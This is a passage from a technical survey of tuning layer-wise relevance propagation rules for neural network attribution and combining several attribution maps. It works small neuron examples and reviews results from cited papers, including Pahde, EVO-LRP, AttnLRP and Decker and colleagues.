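The table compares six values of γ by the summed squared errors of the predicted effects, first over the three single removals and then over all seven possible removals.

| γ | Scores | Error, single removals | Error, all seven removals |
|---|---|---|---|
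| 0 | (2, 1, −2) | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | (1.69, 0.85, −1.54) | **0.72** | 3.20 |
| 0.25 | (1.43, 0.71, −1.14) | 1.00 | **2.71** |
| 0.5 | (1.2, 0.6, −0.8) | 1.64 | 3.08 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5, −0.5) | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 10 | (0.71, 0.35, −0.06) | 4.25 | 6.33 |

Testing only single removals leads to choosing γ = 0.1. LRP-0 overstates the score of $x_1$ by 1, and a small γ corrects part of that, but it also shrinks the score of $x_3$, which was already correct. Testing all seven removals leads to choosing γ = 0.25. They include the joint removal of $x_1$ and $x_2$, for which LRP-0 predicts an effect of 3 when the true effect is 1. That error accounts for 4 of the 5 points in the last column, so a larger γ fits better.

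The result differs for other perturbation scores. Faithfulness correlation on single removals is highest at γ = 0 (0.97) and falls to 0.89 at γ = 10. Pixel flipping can't be used to select γ, because the three features have the same order for every γ and the AOPC is therefore always 0.75.

LRP rules can also be chosen to match a slower method's attributions instead of the perturbation effects. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, suggest searching for LRP settings that imitate SHAP. For the neuron, LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 gives (1.43, 0.71, −1.14), close to the Shapley values of (1.33, 0.83, −1.17), which take eight forward passes to compute.

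The choice of γ depends on the sample inputs as well as the score. At (1.01, 1, 2), where the neuron is barely active, removing the features one at a time has effects of 0.01, 0.01 and −2. The squared error is 1.98 for γ = 0, 3.63 for γ = 0.1, and higher still for the larger values of γ in the table. Tuning on this input and the original one together would therefore select γ = 0, although γ = 0.1 was better on the original alone.

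Setting γ = 0.1 also makes the scores more stable. For this second input they are only (0.05, 0.05, −0.09), so they barely change when the neuron switches off, whereas the LRP-0 scores jump. But the score of −0.09 for $x_3$ greatly understates the effect of removing $x_3$, which would raise the output by 2. A search that minimises average sensitivity would therefore favour the larger γ, while one that minimises infidelity would favour LRP-0.

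A small sample can also miss numerical failures. Bermúdez Schettino found that adding a positive ε to the denominator, without further precautions, broke the heatmap of one image but gave a valid heatmap for another.

Gradient descent is effective for finding masks but of little use for this search when the score is pixel flipping. A small change in γ usually leaves the pixel ranking unchanged, so the score stays the same, and when two pixels do swap places, the score jumps. Researchers have therefore tried every setting on a grid or used search methods that need only the candidates' scores.

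### Canonization

In many networks, the same function can be written as different sequences of layers, which further complicates the choice of rules. LRP-0 is largely unaffected, since it agrees with gradient × input in a ReLU network, but rewriting the layers can change the relevance scores that the other rules produce.

The usual cause is batch normalisation, a layer that stabilises training by rescaling the output $z$ of the layer before it. Once training is over, it applies a fixed formula:

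$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = w_{\mathrm{BN}}\, \frac{z - m}{\sqrt{v + \delta}} + b_{\mathrm{BN}} .$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are a mean and a variance stored during training, $\delta$ is a small constant, and $w_{\mathrm{BN}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{BN}}$ are learned. Suppose the three-input neuron is built from a layer that computes $-x_1 - x_2 + x_3$ and a normalisation layer that multiplies the result by −1. The function is unchanged, but $x_3$ now has the only positive weight in the lower layer, so LRP-γ favours it. With γ = 1, the scores are (−2, −1, 4) instead of (1, 0.5, −0.5), so every sign is wrong. Both sets sum to 1, so checking conservation would not reveal the error.

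Canonization removes such layers without changing the function. If batch normalisation follows a layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$, a single layer with these values does the work of both:

$$w' = \frac{w_{\mathrm{BN}}}{\sqrt{v + \delta}}\, w , \qquad b' = \frac{w_{\mathrm{BN}}}{\sqrt{v + \delta}}\,(b - m) + b_{\mathrm{BN}} .$$

For the neuron, the merged weights are (1, 1, −1) again and LRP-γ gives its usual scores.

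Merging normalisation into a convolution is simple in VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet classifiers, where the normalisation comes straight after the convolution. DenseNets are harder, because a ReLU comes between the normalisation and the next convolution, and each block passes its output to all later blocks. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalisation and the ReLU, and keep the output unchanged by making the ReLU's threshold depend on the normalisation. They can then merge the normalisation into the convolution that follows.

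They compared explanations before and after canonization on photographs from 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Two standard composites used LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, one with α = 1 and the other with α = 2. These are the AOPC values, measured by blurring regions of the image:

| Network | α = 1, before | α = 1, after | α = 2, before | α = 2, after |
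|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

DenseNet benefits most from canonization. Its average sensitivity also fell, from 0.63 to 0.19 with α = 1. Before canonization, its maps looked concise because they concentrated on small groups of pixels. The low AOPC indicates that the network did not depend on those pixels, so a search that rewarded conciseness alone would have selected the worse maps.

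EfficientNet is the exception. Pahde and colleagues attribute its drop from 0.29 to 0.20 after canonization to the α = 2 composite, which they consider unsuitable for that network. But before canonization this composite did slightly better than the α = 1 composite, so the drop comes from combining the α = 2 composite with canonization. This is a reason to include canonization in the search when tuning LRP on such a network.

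### A grid search on VGG-13

Pahde and colleagues divided the layers of a VGG-13 classifier with batch normalisation into four groups: early, middle and late convolutions, and the fully connected layers. They assigned each group one of the six γ values in the neuron table, which gives $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations. Running each with and without canonization gives 2,592 settings. For every setting they measured the AOPC, average sensitivity, localisation, conciseness and how much the map changes when computed for a different, random class.

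They plotted each measure against the γ of one group of layers, averaged over all settings of the other three groups. Average sensitivity depended mainly on γ in the early convolutions and hardly at all on γ in the other groups. The difference between classes' maps depended mostly on γ in the fully connected layers. That fits the traditional composite, which uses LRP-ε near the output to keep maps specific to a class.

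The best settings for faithfulness, localisation and conciseness differed and gave visibly different heatmaps. All three had a high γ in the early convolutions, which removes noise from the heatmap. For faithfulness, the best γ in those layers depended heavily on canonization, so a value tuned on the original network may be a poor choice for the canonized one.

Averages of this kind show what each group of layers contributes, but they can hide settings that work well only in combination. Researchers can look for these in a grid, since every combination has a score. However, the number of combinations multiplies with every new choice. Giving each of VGG-13's 13 weight layers its own γ, for example, would mean $6^{13}$ combinations, or about 13 billion.

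A grid search also needs a score that varies between settings. On PASCAL VOC, Pahde and colleagues computed faithfulness correlations for the standard composites and a related method, Excitation Backprop, on several classifiers. They had already enlarged the perturbations because smaller ones barely changed the networks' outputs. Even so, the correlations for VGG-16, two ResNets and EfficientNet-B0 all lay between 0.00 and 0.05, a range too narrow to help a search much. The AOPC separated the same methods better, with values from 0.11 to 0.27.

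Bermúdez Schettino also searched for the LRP settings with the best pixel-flipping results and concluded that the choice of measure and the way the heatmap is drawn both significantly affect the explanations. The thesis recommends defining the requirements for each use separately, since no setting suits every use.

### Swarms and expected regions

Particle swarm optimisation handles many parameters better than grid search. It starts with a set of random settings, called particles, and scores each one. Each particle then moves towards both the best setting it has found and the best that any particle has found. Repeating this concentrates the search in promising areas, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best setting.

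*Optimizing Post-hoc Explainability Algorithm for Finding Faithful and Understandable Explanations* (Tamajka, Veselý and Šimko, 2022) tunes LRP with a modified swarm optimization algorithm. Its objective combines AOPC with a term that rewards a map for placing relevance where people expect it. The method outperformed the standard LRP settings on two brain-scan datasets, BraTS and ADNI, and on a dataset of short reviews classified as positive or negative.

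The second term is included because a faithful map can be unreadable. KInIT's *Explainable AI*, a project page from the institute behind this work, illustrates the trade-off with two maps for a photograph of a parrot. One highlights a few tidy regions but omits another that strongly influenced the prediction. The other may describe the network better but is overwhelming. The project therefore looks for settings that do well on both fidelity and understandability, and it tried three measures of understandability.

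However, the two terms conflict when an explanation is most useful. Suppose a classifier of brain scans relies on a mark at the edge of the image. A map that shows this has a high AOPC, because removing the mark changes the output, but the term for expected regions penalises it. If that term outweighs the AOPC, the swarm will select rules that move relevance from the mark to the brain. KInIT planned a more direct test of usefulness, in which people use explanations from tuned and less well-tuned methods to judge whether a language model has correctly matched a social media post to a known false claim.

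Particle swarm optimization can also tune the LRP rules for a single input, but this is much slower than running LRP once. For a transformer that classifies brain scans, a search with five particles and at most five iterations took about an hour per person, compared with 30 seconds for one LRP explanation. The chosen rules can also overfit to that one scan.

### EVO-LRP

*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) gives every layer of VGG-16 its own parameter and searches for good settings with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). In each round, CMA-ES draws candidate settings from a multivariate normal distribution, scores them, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones and reshapes its spread. Reshaping the spread allows the search to account for interactions between layers, for instance when raising α in one layer works best together with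 lowering it in the next.

The tuning used 64 ImageNet photographs and up to 300 rounds of 100 candidates each, so a run computes up to 1.92 million LRP explanations. At the speed that Samek and colleagues measured for VGG-16, the LRP passes for a full run would take about 2.6 hours, and the perturbation tests would add to that. This is a long time if only one explanation is needed, but the tuned rules can be reused, so a network that will produce millions of explanations needs little extra time for each.

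In the main experiment every layer had the same rule, either LRP-αβ or LRP-ε, and only the parameter varied from layer to layer. The reported means on the ImageNet validation images are:

| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.070 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
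| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| Tuned LRP-αβ | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |
| Tuned LRP-ε | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |

LIME, a perturbation method, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. At face value, the results show that tuning made LRP-αβ 17 times as faithful as LRP-0.

But the faithfulness column cannot contain what Zhang and colleagues define as faithfulness. Their formula is the absolute value of a correlation:

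$$\mathrm{FC} = \big|\, \mathrm{corr}\big( f(x_{\setminus S}),\, R_S \big) \big| ,$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input without the features in $S$ and $R_S$ is their relevance. No correlation exceeds 1, so neither 1.46 nor 2.24 is possible. The sparseness column has a similar problem. The printed formula divides the sum of the absolute scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. That ratio is never below 1, and it is larger for diffuse maps than for concise ones, yet all the reported values are below 1. They may be Gini indices, a standard measure of how unequally the relevance is distributed. For average sensitivity, the text gives a range of 0 to 1 but the table contains 1.16.

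The absolute value would be a questionable target even if the numbers fitted it. Removing relevant features should lower the output, so a good map correlates negatively with the remaining output. The absolute value turns this negative correlation into a high score, but it gives the same score to a map with every sign reversed. When the neuron's inputs are removed one at a time, (2, 1, −2) and (−2, −1, 2) both score 0.97, although the second map assigns positive relevance to $x_3$, which lowers the output.

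The result for LRP-ε raises another doubt. The search could choose any ε above 0 and up to 1 in each layer, and with a tiny ε in every layer, LRP-ε is practically LRP-0. Tuning for faithfulness should therefore at least match LRP-0 on the tuning images, but the table gives 0.058 for the tuned rule and 0.086 for LRP-0. Perhaps the search did not reach the optimum, the settings tuned on 64 images did not work as well on the rest, or the row describes settings tuned for another measure.

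The improvement in average sensitivity is more plausible, since LRP-αβ avoids the shattered gradients that make LRP-0 unstable. But the printed formula does not normalise the maps, so smaller scores alone would lower the average sensitivity. For the neuron, the absolute scores sum to 5 under LRP-0 and 1 under LRP-αβ with α = 1.

Zhang and colleagues also optimized pairs of measures together. The best compromise scored 1.44 on faithfulness and 0.672 on sparseness, close to the 1.46 and 0.670 found by separate searches. For LRP-αβ on VGG-16, then, there was little trade-off between these measures, unlike in the VGG-13 grid. Still, maps tuned for sparseness highlighted the outlines of objects, while maps tuned for faithfulness or sensitivity highlighted broad areas.

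They then extended the search to rules that mix types across layers, as the traditional composites do. The mixed rules did not consistently beat a single rule type with tuned parameters. This reflects the limits of the search more than those of composites, because the space of mixed rules contains every uniform setting, so its best member is at least as good as the best uniform rule. Zhang and colleagues name the high dimension of the space and the amount of computation required as the obstacles. On VOC, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that a composite set by eye far outperformed uniform rules, which also suggests that better mixtures exist, at least for localisation. Starting the search from such a composite would be an obvious next step.

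### Rules for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image classifiers, need new rules before there is anything to tune. They divide the input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. Their attention layers mix information between tokens:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left( \frac{Q K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} \right) , \qquad O = A V .$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, all computed from the tokens, and $d$ is the length of a query. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1.

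The standard LRP rules assume fixed weights, but the attention weights $A$ depend on the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) reports that earlier attempts to apply those rules were numerically unstable at the softmax and violated conservation at the matrix products. A later approach treated the softmax and the normalisation layers as constants. This is stable, but no relevance reaches the queries and keys, so the map doesn't show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

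AttnLRP replaces each operation with its linear approximation and shares the relevance according to that. If output $j$ of an operation has the value $f_j(x)$ and the derivative $J_{ji}$ with respect to input $i$, then input $i$ receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = J_{ji}\, x_i\, \frac{R_j}{f_j(x)} ,$$

and the constant term of the approximation absorbs the rest. For a softmax with outputs $s_i$, inserting the derivatives gives

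$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \Big( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \Big) .$$

A softmax with inputs (2, 0) has outputs of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output carries a relevance of 1 and the second none, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, and the constant term absorbs the remaining 0.76. The first output is already close to its maximum of 1, where the input has little further influence. The formula also avoids dividing by small numbers, which made earlier rules unstable.

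A product of two variable factors, $ab$, needs its own rule because the linear approximation assigns the whole product to each factor, which would double the relevance at every attention layer. Giving each factor half conserves relevance, and half the product is also each factor's Shapley value when the baseline is zero.

Achtibat and colleagues report that their method gives more faithful attributions than existing methods, including perturbation methods, on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers. The same backward pass also scores the neurons inside the network.

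New rules for attention do not remove the need for tuning, because transformers also contain many ordinary linear layers that still need a γ or an ε. According to Zhang and colleagues, AttnLRP's parameters came from a grid search over a fixed list of values for one type of rule, using measures similar to their own.

The best rules can differ even between transformers for the same kind of data, as with single-cell models, which take the activity of the genes in one cell as input. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) ranks genes by relevance, masks them and measures the effect on the model, then selects the most faithful combination of LRP rules separately for each of three architectures. The relevance scores used for the ranking come from different cells than those used in the test, so the ranking is less likely to benefit from chance features of individual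 cells. LRP was more faithful than the other explanation methods on all three models, but it had an advantage because its rules were selected with the same masking test.

### Separate winners for localisation and faithfulness

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives both gradients and the LRP-αβ family from a single model of the backward pass as a two-player game. A token starts at the output and moves backward through the network. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is can stop or move the token to one of the neuron's inputs, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A feature's score is the weighted frequency with which the game reaches it on the first player's turn, minus the weighted frequency on the opponent's turn, all multiplied by the output.

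For the three-input neuron and LRP-αβ with α = 1, the player moves to each positive input with a probability proportional to its contribution. These probabilities are 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for $x_2$, which reproduces the scores (0.67, 0.33, 0).

The game provides new parameters to tune. One is a temperature τ, which raises each contribution to the power 1/τ before the player chooses. At τ = 1 this is ordinary LRP-αβ. At τ = 0.4 the neuron's scores become (0.85, 0.15, 0), so the larger contribution receives most of the relevance. Another parameter gives less weight to attention that would vary under noise in the input.

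*Playing the Network Backward* compares these variants with earlier methods under a stricter protocol than the other searches. It tries 2,021 settings across all methods on 50 ImageNet images, one per class. For each method, it separately selects one setting for localisation and one for faithfulness, then evaluates both on 565 other images. The table contains the settings selected for localisation on a vision transformer. Localisation is the share of relevance on the object. Pixel flipping is the area under the output curve for the first 20% of removals, so lower is better.

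| Method | Localisation | Pixel flipping | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 2 | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Game, untuned (τ = 1) | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Game, tuned (τ = 0.4) | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

Tuning the game for localisation raised its localisation score from 0.509 to 0.711 but made both other measures worse. A low temperature concentrates relevance on a few patches of the object and drops evidence elsewhere that the network also used. Tuning the game for faithfulness instead improved its pixel-flipping score to 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP's 6.43 (lower is better).

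If the setting that puts the most relevance on the object can do worse at pixel flipping than the untuned rule, then judging composites by how well they localise relevance within object boxes cannot replace a perturbation test.

The tuned settings carried over to other photographs. On 2,743 test samples from PASCAL VOC, the game used its ImageNet parameters, while every competing method was tuned again. The game still had the best localisation, at 0.459 compared with 0.413 for the best competitor, and LRP rules still had the best faithfulness. Carrying a setting over to another network is riskier. In the pixel-flipping tests on ImageNet, the best rule was AttnLRP for the vision transformer, LRP-ε for VGG-16 and LRP-γ for ResNet-50.

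## Combining several attribution maps into one

The best propagation rule and the best attribution method both vary from network to network. An engineer can avoid relying on one method by computing several attribution maps of the same prediction and combining them, which is called aggregation. The combined map is a hybrid if it uses maps from both backpropagation and perturbation methods, or if all the maps come from backward passes but perturbation tests set their weights.

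### Why the maps disagree

Attribution methods often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues report that 84% of the practitioners they interviewed said they encountered such disagreement in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey report that, across the six methods and four tasks in the same study, the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

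Much of this disagreement is between correctly calculated maps. For example, LRP-0 gives the neuron's $x_1$ a score of 2, while occlusion gives it 1. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference point, the path to it, the distribution of the perturbations, and the quantity that a backward pass conserves. Which of two maps counts as correct therefore usually depends on which assumptions one prefers.

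*GRANITE* (2026) focuses on two reasons attribution methods disagree. They divide the effects of feature interactions differently, as occlusion and the Shapley value do for the neuron, and they treat correlated features differently. If $x_4$ depends on $x_3$ in the data, a method reflects this dependence when it fills in missing values based on the remaining features, but not when it fills them in independently.

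Other disagreement between maps is closer to measurement error, such as the noise from shattered gradients. Averaging reduces this error because independent errors partly cancel, but an average of maps that measure different quantities doesn't measure either quantity. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) partly accepts that different methods measure different things, and concludes that nobody should call a model's explanations stable after testing only one method. Its results also depended on the network. The variation across methods was 1.3% for DenseNet201, whereas InceptionV3 showed a degradation of 17.3%.

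Maps also need a common scale before averaging. Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, combined seven methods whose raw scores had very different ranges. Without normalisation, the average looked almost exactly like the map from PolyCAM, a class activation method with large scores. Of the four remedies they compared, stretching each map linearly to the range 0 to 1 gave the best insertion score, and dividing by the map's total size gave the best deletion score. They chose a third, subtracting the map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, because it came close to the best on both scores.

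A normalised LRP map no longer sums to the output, so its values are no longer in units of the output. These scores do not measure that drawback. The neuron's maps are already in units of the output and can be averaged without normalisation.

### Means and medians

The simplest aggregate of $k$ maps $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^k$ is the plain mean:

$$\bar\phi = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi^i .$$

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explainability methods for neural networks stabilizes explanations*, justify it by supposing that one true explanation $\phi^{*}$ exists and that every method misses it by some error. The squared error of the mean is then the average squared error minus the spread of the maps:

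$$\lVert \bar\phi - \phi^{*} \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{k} \sum_i \lVert \phi^i - \phi^{*} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{k} \sum_i \lVert \phi^i - \bar\phi \rVert^2 .$$

The mean of several attribution maps is therefore never worse than the individual methods are on average, though it can be worse than the best one. Using the formula requires a true explanation, which nobody can produce.

Mahlau and Nolde credit Rieger and Hansen with showing that an average of several explanations resists adversarial attacks better than a single explanation. This is plausible because an attacker has to mislead several methods at once.

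Bhatt and colleagues derive the mean from a more general idea, centroid aggregation, which looks for the map with the smallest total distance to all the others:

$$\phi_{\text{agg}} = \underset{\phi}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{k} D(\phi, \phi^i)^p .$$

With Euclidean distance and $p = 2$, the combined map is the mean of the individual maps. With the sum of absolute differences and $p = 1$, it is the median of each feature's scores. If the maps are rankings and $D$ counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in opposite orders, this method is the Kemeny–Young voting rule.

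For the neuron, the LRP-0, occlusion and Shapley scores have a mean of (1.44, 0.94, −1.72) and a median of (1.33, 1, −2). The median is safer when one method fails. If a numerical failure raised the LRP-0 score for $x_1$ to 200, the mean would rise to 67, but the median would stay at 1.33.

A convex combination gives the maps unequal weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. For two maps this is

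$$\phi_{\text{agg}} = w\,\phi^1 + (1 - w)\,\phi^2 , \qquad 0 \le w \le 1 ,$$

and Bhatt and colleagues prove that its average sensitivity $\mu_A$ obeys

$$\mu_A(\phi_{\text{agg}}) \le w\,\mu_A(\phi^1) + (1 - w)\,\mu_A(\phi^2) .$$

They conclude that the combination is at most as sensitive as either map alone. This claim is too strong, because the right-hand side is an average of the two sensitivities and can exceed the smaller one. At (1.01, 1, 2), where the neuron is barely active, lowering $x_1$ by 0.02 moves the LRP-0 map by a distance of 2.45 and the occlusion map by 0.017. Their plain mean moves by 1.23, about half as far as the LRP-0 map and 70 times as far as the occlusion map.

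Choosing $w$ to minimise sensitivity avoids this, since the search can give all the weight to the more stable map. When two maps change in opposite directions, a mixture can change less than either, so the best weight can lie between 0 and 1. Bhatt and colleagues argue that it is always 0 or 1, but this is true of their upper bound on sensitivity, not of sensitivity itself.

Averaging can also make an explanation harder to read. The maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each give a nonzero score to only one feature, but their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), gives both features scores of equal size. Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity by the entropy of the absolute scores, which is lowest when one feature has all the attribution. They propose two searches for a simple map among the candidates and their mixtures. On one handwritten digit, the better search found a map with a complexity of 3.208, compared with 3.688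 for the simplest single map. They present this as a visual example and don't report an average over many images.

Bhatt and colleagues' other method, Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA), combines explanations of different inputs. It averages the Shapley values of the training examples nearest to $x$, giving closer examples more weight. Average sensitivity fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on census data, from 0.22 to 0.13 on measurements of iris flowers and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records. The comparison covers stability and complexity but doesn't test faithfulness. Because the Shapley values of $x$ itself need not enter the average, AVA could give a stable explanation of how the model treats similar inputs but miss what is unusual about $x$.

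### Weighting scores by agreement

Rieger and Hansen's second aggregate lowers the scores of features on which the methods disagree. It divides each feature's mean score by the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its scores across the maps:

$$\phi_{\text{var},j} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\phi^i_j}{\sigma_j + \epsilon} .$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For LRP-0 and occlusion on the neuron, the standard deviations are 0.5, 0 and 0, and with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the scores become (1.5, 2, −4). The score of $x_2$ now exceeds that of $x_1$ only because the methods agree on $x_2$.

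Mahlau and Nolde took further formulas of this kind from Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding good settings in few trials. At each step it scores the candidate settings with an acquisition function, which balances a candidate's expected value against the uncertainty about it. Despite the title of their paper, Mahlau and Nolde do not run an optimisation or search for weights. They apply an acquisition function once to every pixel, using the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its scores across the maps. The most successful one was the upper confidence bound (UCB):

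$$\phi_{\text{UCB},j} = \mu_j + \varepsilon\,\sigma_j .$$

Bayesian optimisation normally uses a positive $\varepsilon$ because uncertain settings are worth trying. For attributions, a negative value worked best, which means that disagreement lowers a pixel's score. With $\varepsilon = -0.5$, the neuron's two maps give (1.25, 1, −2). But if the methods disagreed about a negative score, the same formula would lower it further and overstate the evidence against the output.

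Using a ResNet-18, Mahlau and Nolde combined seven attribution methods, including gradient averages, the optimised masks of iGOS++ and the random masks of RISE. They tuned each formula on ImageNet and reused the settings on German traffic signs, with 2,000 images from each dataset.

| Aggregation | ImageNet insertion | Signs insertion | ImageNet deletion | Signs deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, $\varepsilon = -0.5$ | 0.3896 | 0.6798 | 0.0298 | 0.0657 |
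| Variance-weighted mean | 0.3819 | 0.6739 | 0.0296 | 0.0671 |
| Plain mean | 0.3808 | 0.6740 | 0.0296 | 0.0667 |
| Lower quartile | 0.3713 | 0.6720 | 0.0295 | 0.0675 |
| Probability of improvement | 0.3098 | 0.6306 | 0.0304 | 0.0817 |

Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. On ImageNet, the plain mean had a better insertion score than all seven single methods, though not the best deletion score. UCB improved on the plain mean's insertion score by about 2%, and the variance-weighted mean barely improved on it. Probability of improvement, another acquisition function, failed because it makes the map almost black and white, which loses most of the pixel order that insertion and deletion depend on.

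Adding more maps did not always help. When Mahlau and Nolde added the methods one by one, from best to worst, the insertion score fell after the fourth, fifth and seventh additions, and the deletion score was best with only two methods. They still recommend using all available maps with UCB, since the losses were small and finding the best subset takes a lot of work.

### Fitting the weights to perturbation tests

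Agreement between attribution methods is a poor substitute for evidence about the network. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) choose the maps' weights separately for each prediction by testing the combined map directly.

Their theory covers any quality measure that is an average squared error:

$$\mathcal{Q}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[ \lVert A\phi - t \rVert^2 \big] .$$

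The random matrix $A$ turns the scores into a prediction, and $t$ is the value this prediction should have. Infidelity has this form. When features are removed, $A$ is a row of zeros and ones that adds up their scores, and $t$ is the measured change in output. A lower $\mathcal{Q}$ is better.

Let the combined map be $\phi^{\omega} = \sum_i \omega_i \phi^i$, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Because they sum to 1, the target can move inside the sum:

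$$A\phi^{\omega} - t = \sum_i \omega_i\, e_i , \qquad e_i = A\phi^i - t .$$

The error of the combination is thus the weighted sum of the separate errors, and squaring it gives

$$\mathcal{Q}(\phi^{\omega}) = \omega^{\top} M \omega , \qquad M_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[ e_i^{\top} e_j \big] .$$

Minimising this over the permitted weights is a quadratic programme, which existing software solves quickly. The objective is convex, so it has no poor local optima, which are a problem in mask searches. The problem is also small, since with seven maps $M$ has 49 entries, however many pixels the image has.

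Average sensitivity fits the same scheme if $e_i$ is the change in map $i$ after a small random change to the input. One can optimise both measures by adding their matrices.

#### The neuron

Give LRP-0 the weight $w$ and occlusion the weight $1 - w$. The combined scores are $(1 + w,\, 1,\, -2)$. Over all seven removals, the summed products of the errors are

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

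so the squared error is

$$5w^2 + 2 \cdot 2\,w(1-w) + 3(1-w)^2 = 4w^2 - 2w + 3 .$$

The error is 5 for LRP-0 ($w = 1$) and 3 for occlusion ($w = 0$). It is lowest, at 2.75, when $w = 0.25$. This best mixture is (1.25, 1, −2), which happens to equal the earlier UCB map. The plain mean has an error of 3, the same as occlusion alone.

The off-diagonal entry of $M$ measures how much the two maps' errors overlap. A mixture beats the better map only if this entry is smaller than the better map's own error, as 2 is smaller than 3 here.

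Before combining the maps, Decker and colleagues normalise each one by taking absolute values and dividing by the largest. The example omits this step because it would make $x_3$'s score of −2 positive.

#### The diversity term

Their first theorem splits the combined error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{Q}(\phi^{\omega}) = \sum_i \omega_i\, \mathcal{Q}(\phi^i) - \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_i \omega_i\, \lVert A(\phi^i - \phi^{\omega}) \rVert^2 \Big] .$$

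The first part is the weighted mean of the separate errors. The second part, the diversity term, is never negative and measures how much the maps' predictions differ from the combined prediction. This is Rieger and Hansen's decomposition with measured effects in place of the unknown true explanation, so every term can be computed.

For the neuron at $w = 0.25$, the weighted mean error is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.5. The two maps' predictions differ by 1 in the four removals that include $x_1$ and agree in the other three, so the diversity is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75. Subtracting the diversity from the mean error gives the mixture's error, 2.75, as before. At $w = 0.5$ the diversity rises to 1, but the mean error rises to 4, so the mixture's error is 3, which is worse.

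The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement over the weighted average of the maps. The optimised mixture is also at least as good as the best single map on the perturbations used to fit the weights, because the optimisation could have given that map all the weight.

#### How many perturbations are enough

A second theorem deals with new perturbations. Suppose $\hat\omega$ minimises the error on $m$ random test perturbations. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

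$$\mathcal{Q}(\phi^{\hat\omega}) - \min_{\omega} \mathcal{Q}(\phi^{\omega}) \le C \sqrt{\frac{4 \ln(16k/\delta)}{m}} .$$

The possible loss from using a sample of $m$ perturbations shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many perturbations. A small sample is risky. In the neuron example, an engineer who tests only removing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together and removing all three features will find that LRP-0 predicts both effects exactly. The fitted weight is then $w = 1$, the weight with the largest error over all seven removals.

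The bound is too loose to be very informative at the sample sizes used in the experiments. In the proof, $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error that any of the maps makes on any perturbation. For seven maps, $m = 50$ and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 3.9 times that largest squared error. The loss cannot exceed the largest squared error, so the bound rules nothing out until $m$ passes about 770. Testing the weights on fresh perturbations gives better evidence.

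#### Results on ImageNet

Decker and colleagues did this with 500 random ImageNet photographs, using 50 perturbations per image to fit the weights and 200 new ones to evaluate them. Each perturbation blurred a random fifth of the image. The seven maps came from four gradient methods and three class activation methods. The table lists infidelity for three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, DeiT and Swin.

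| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

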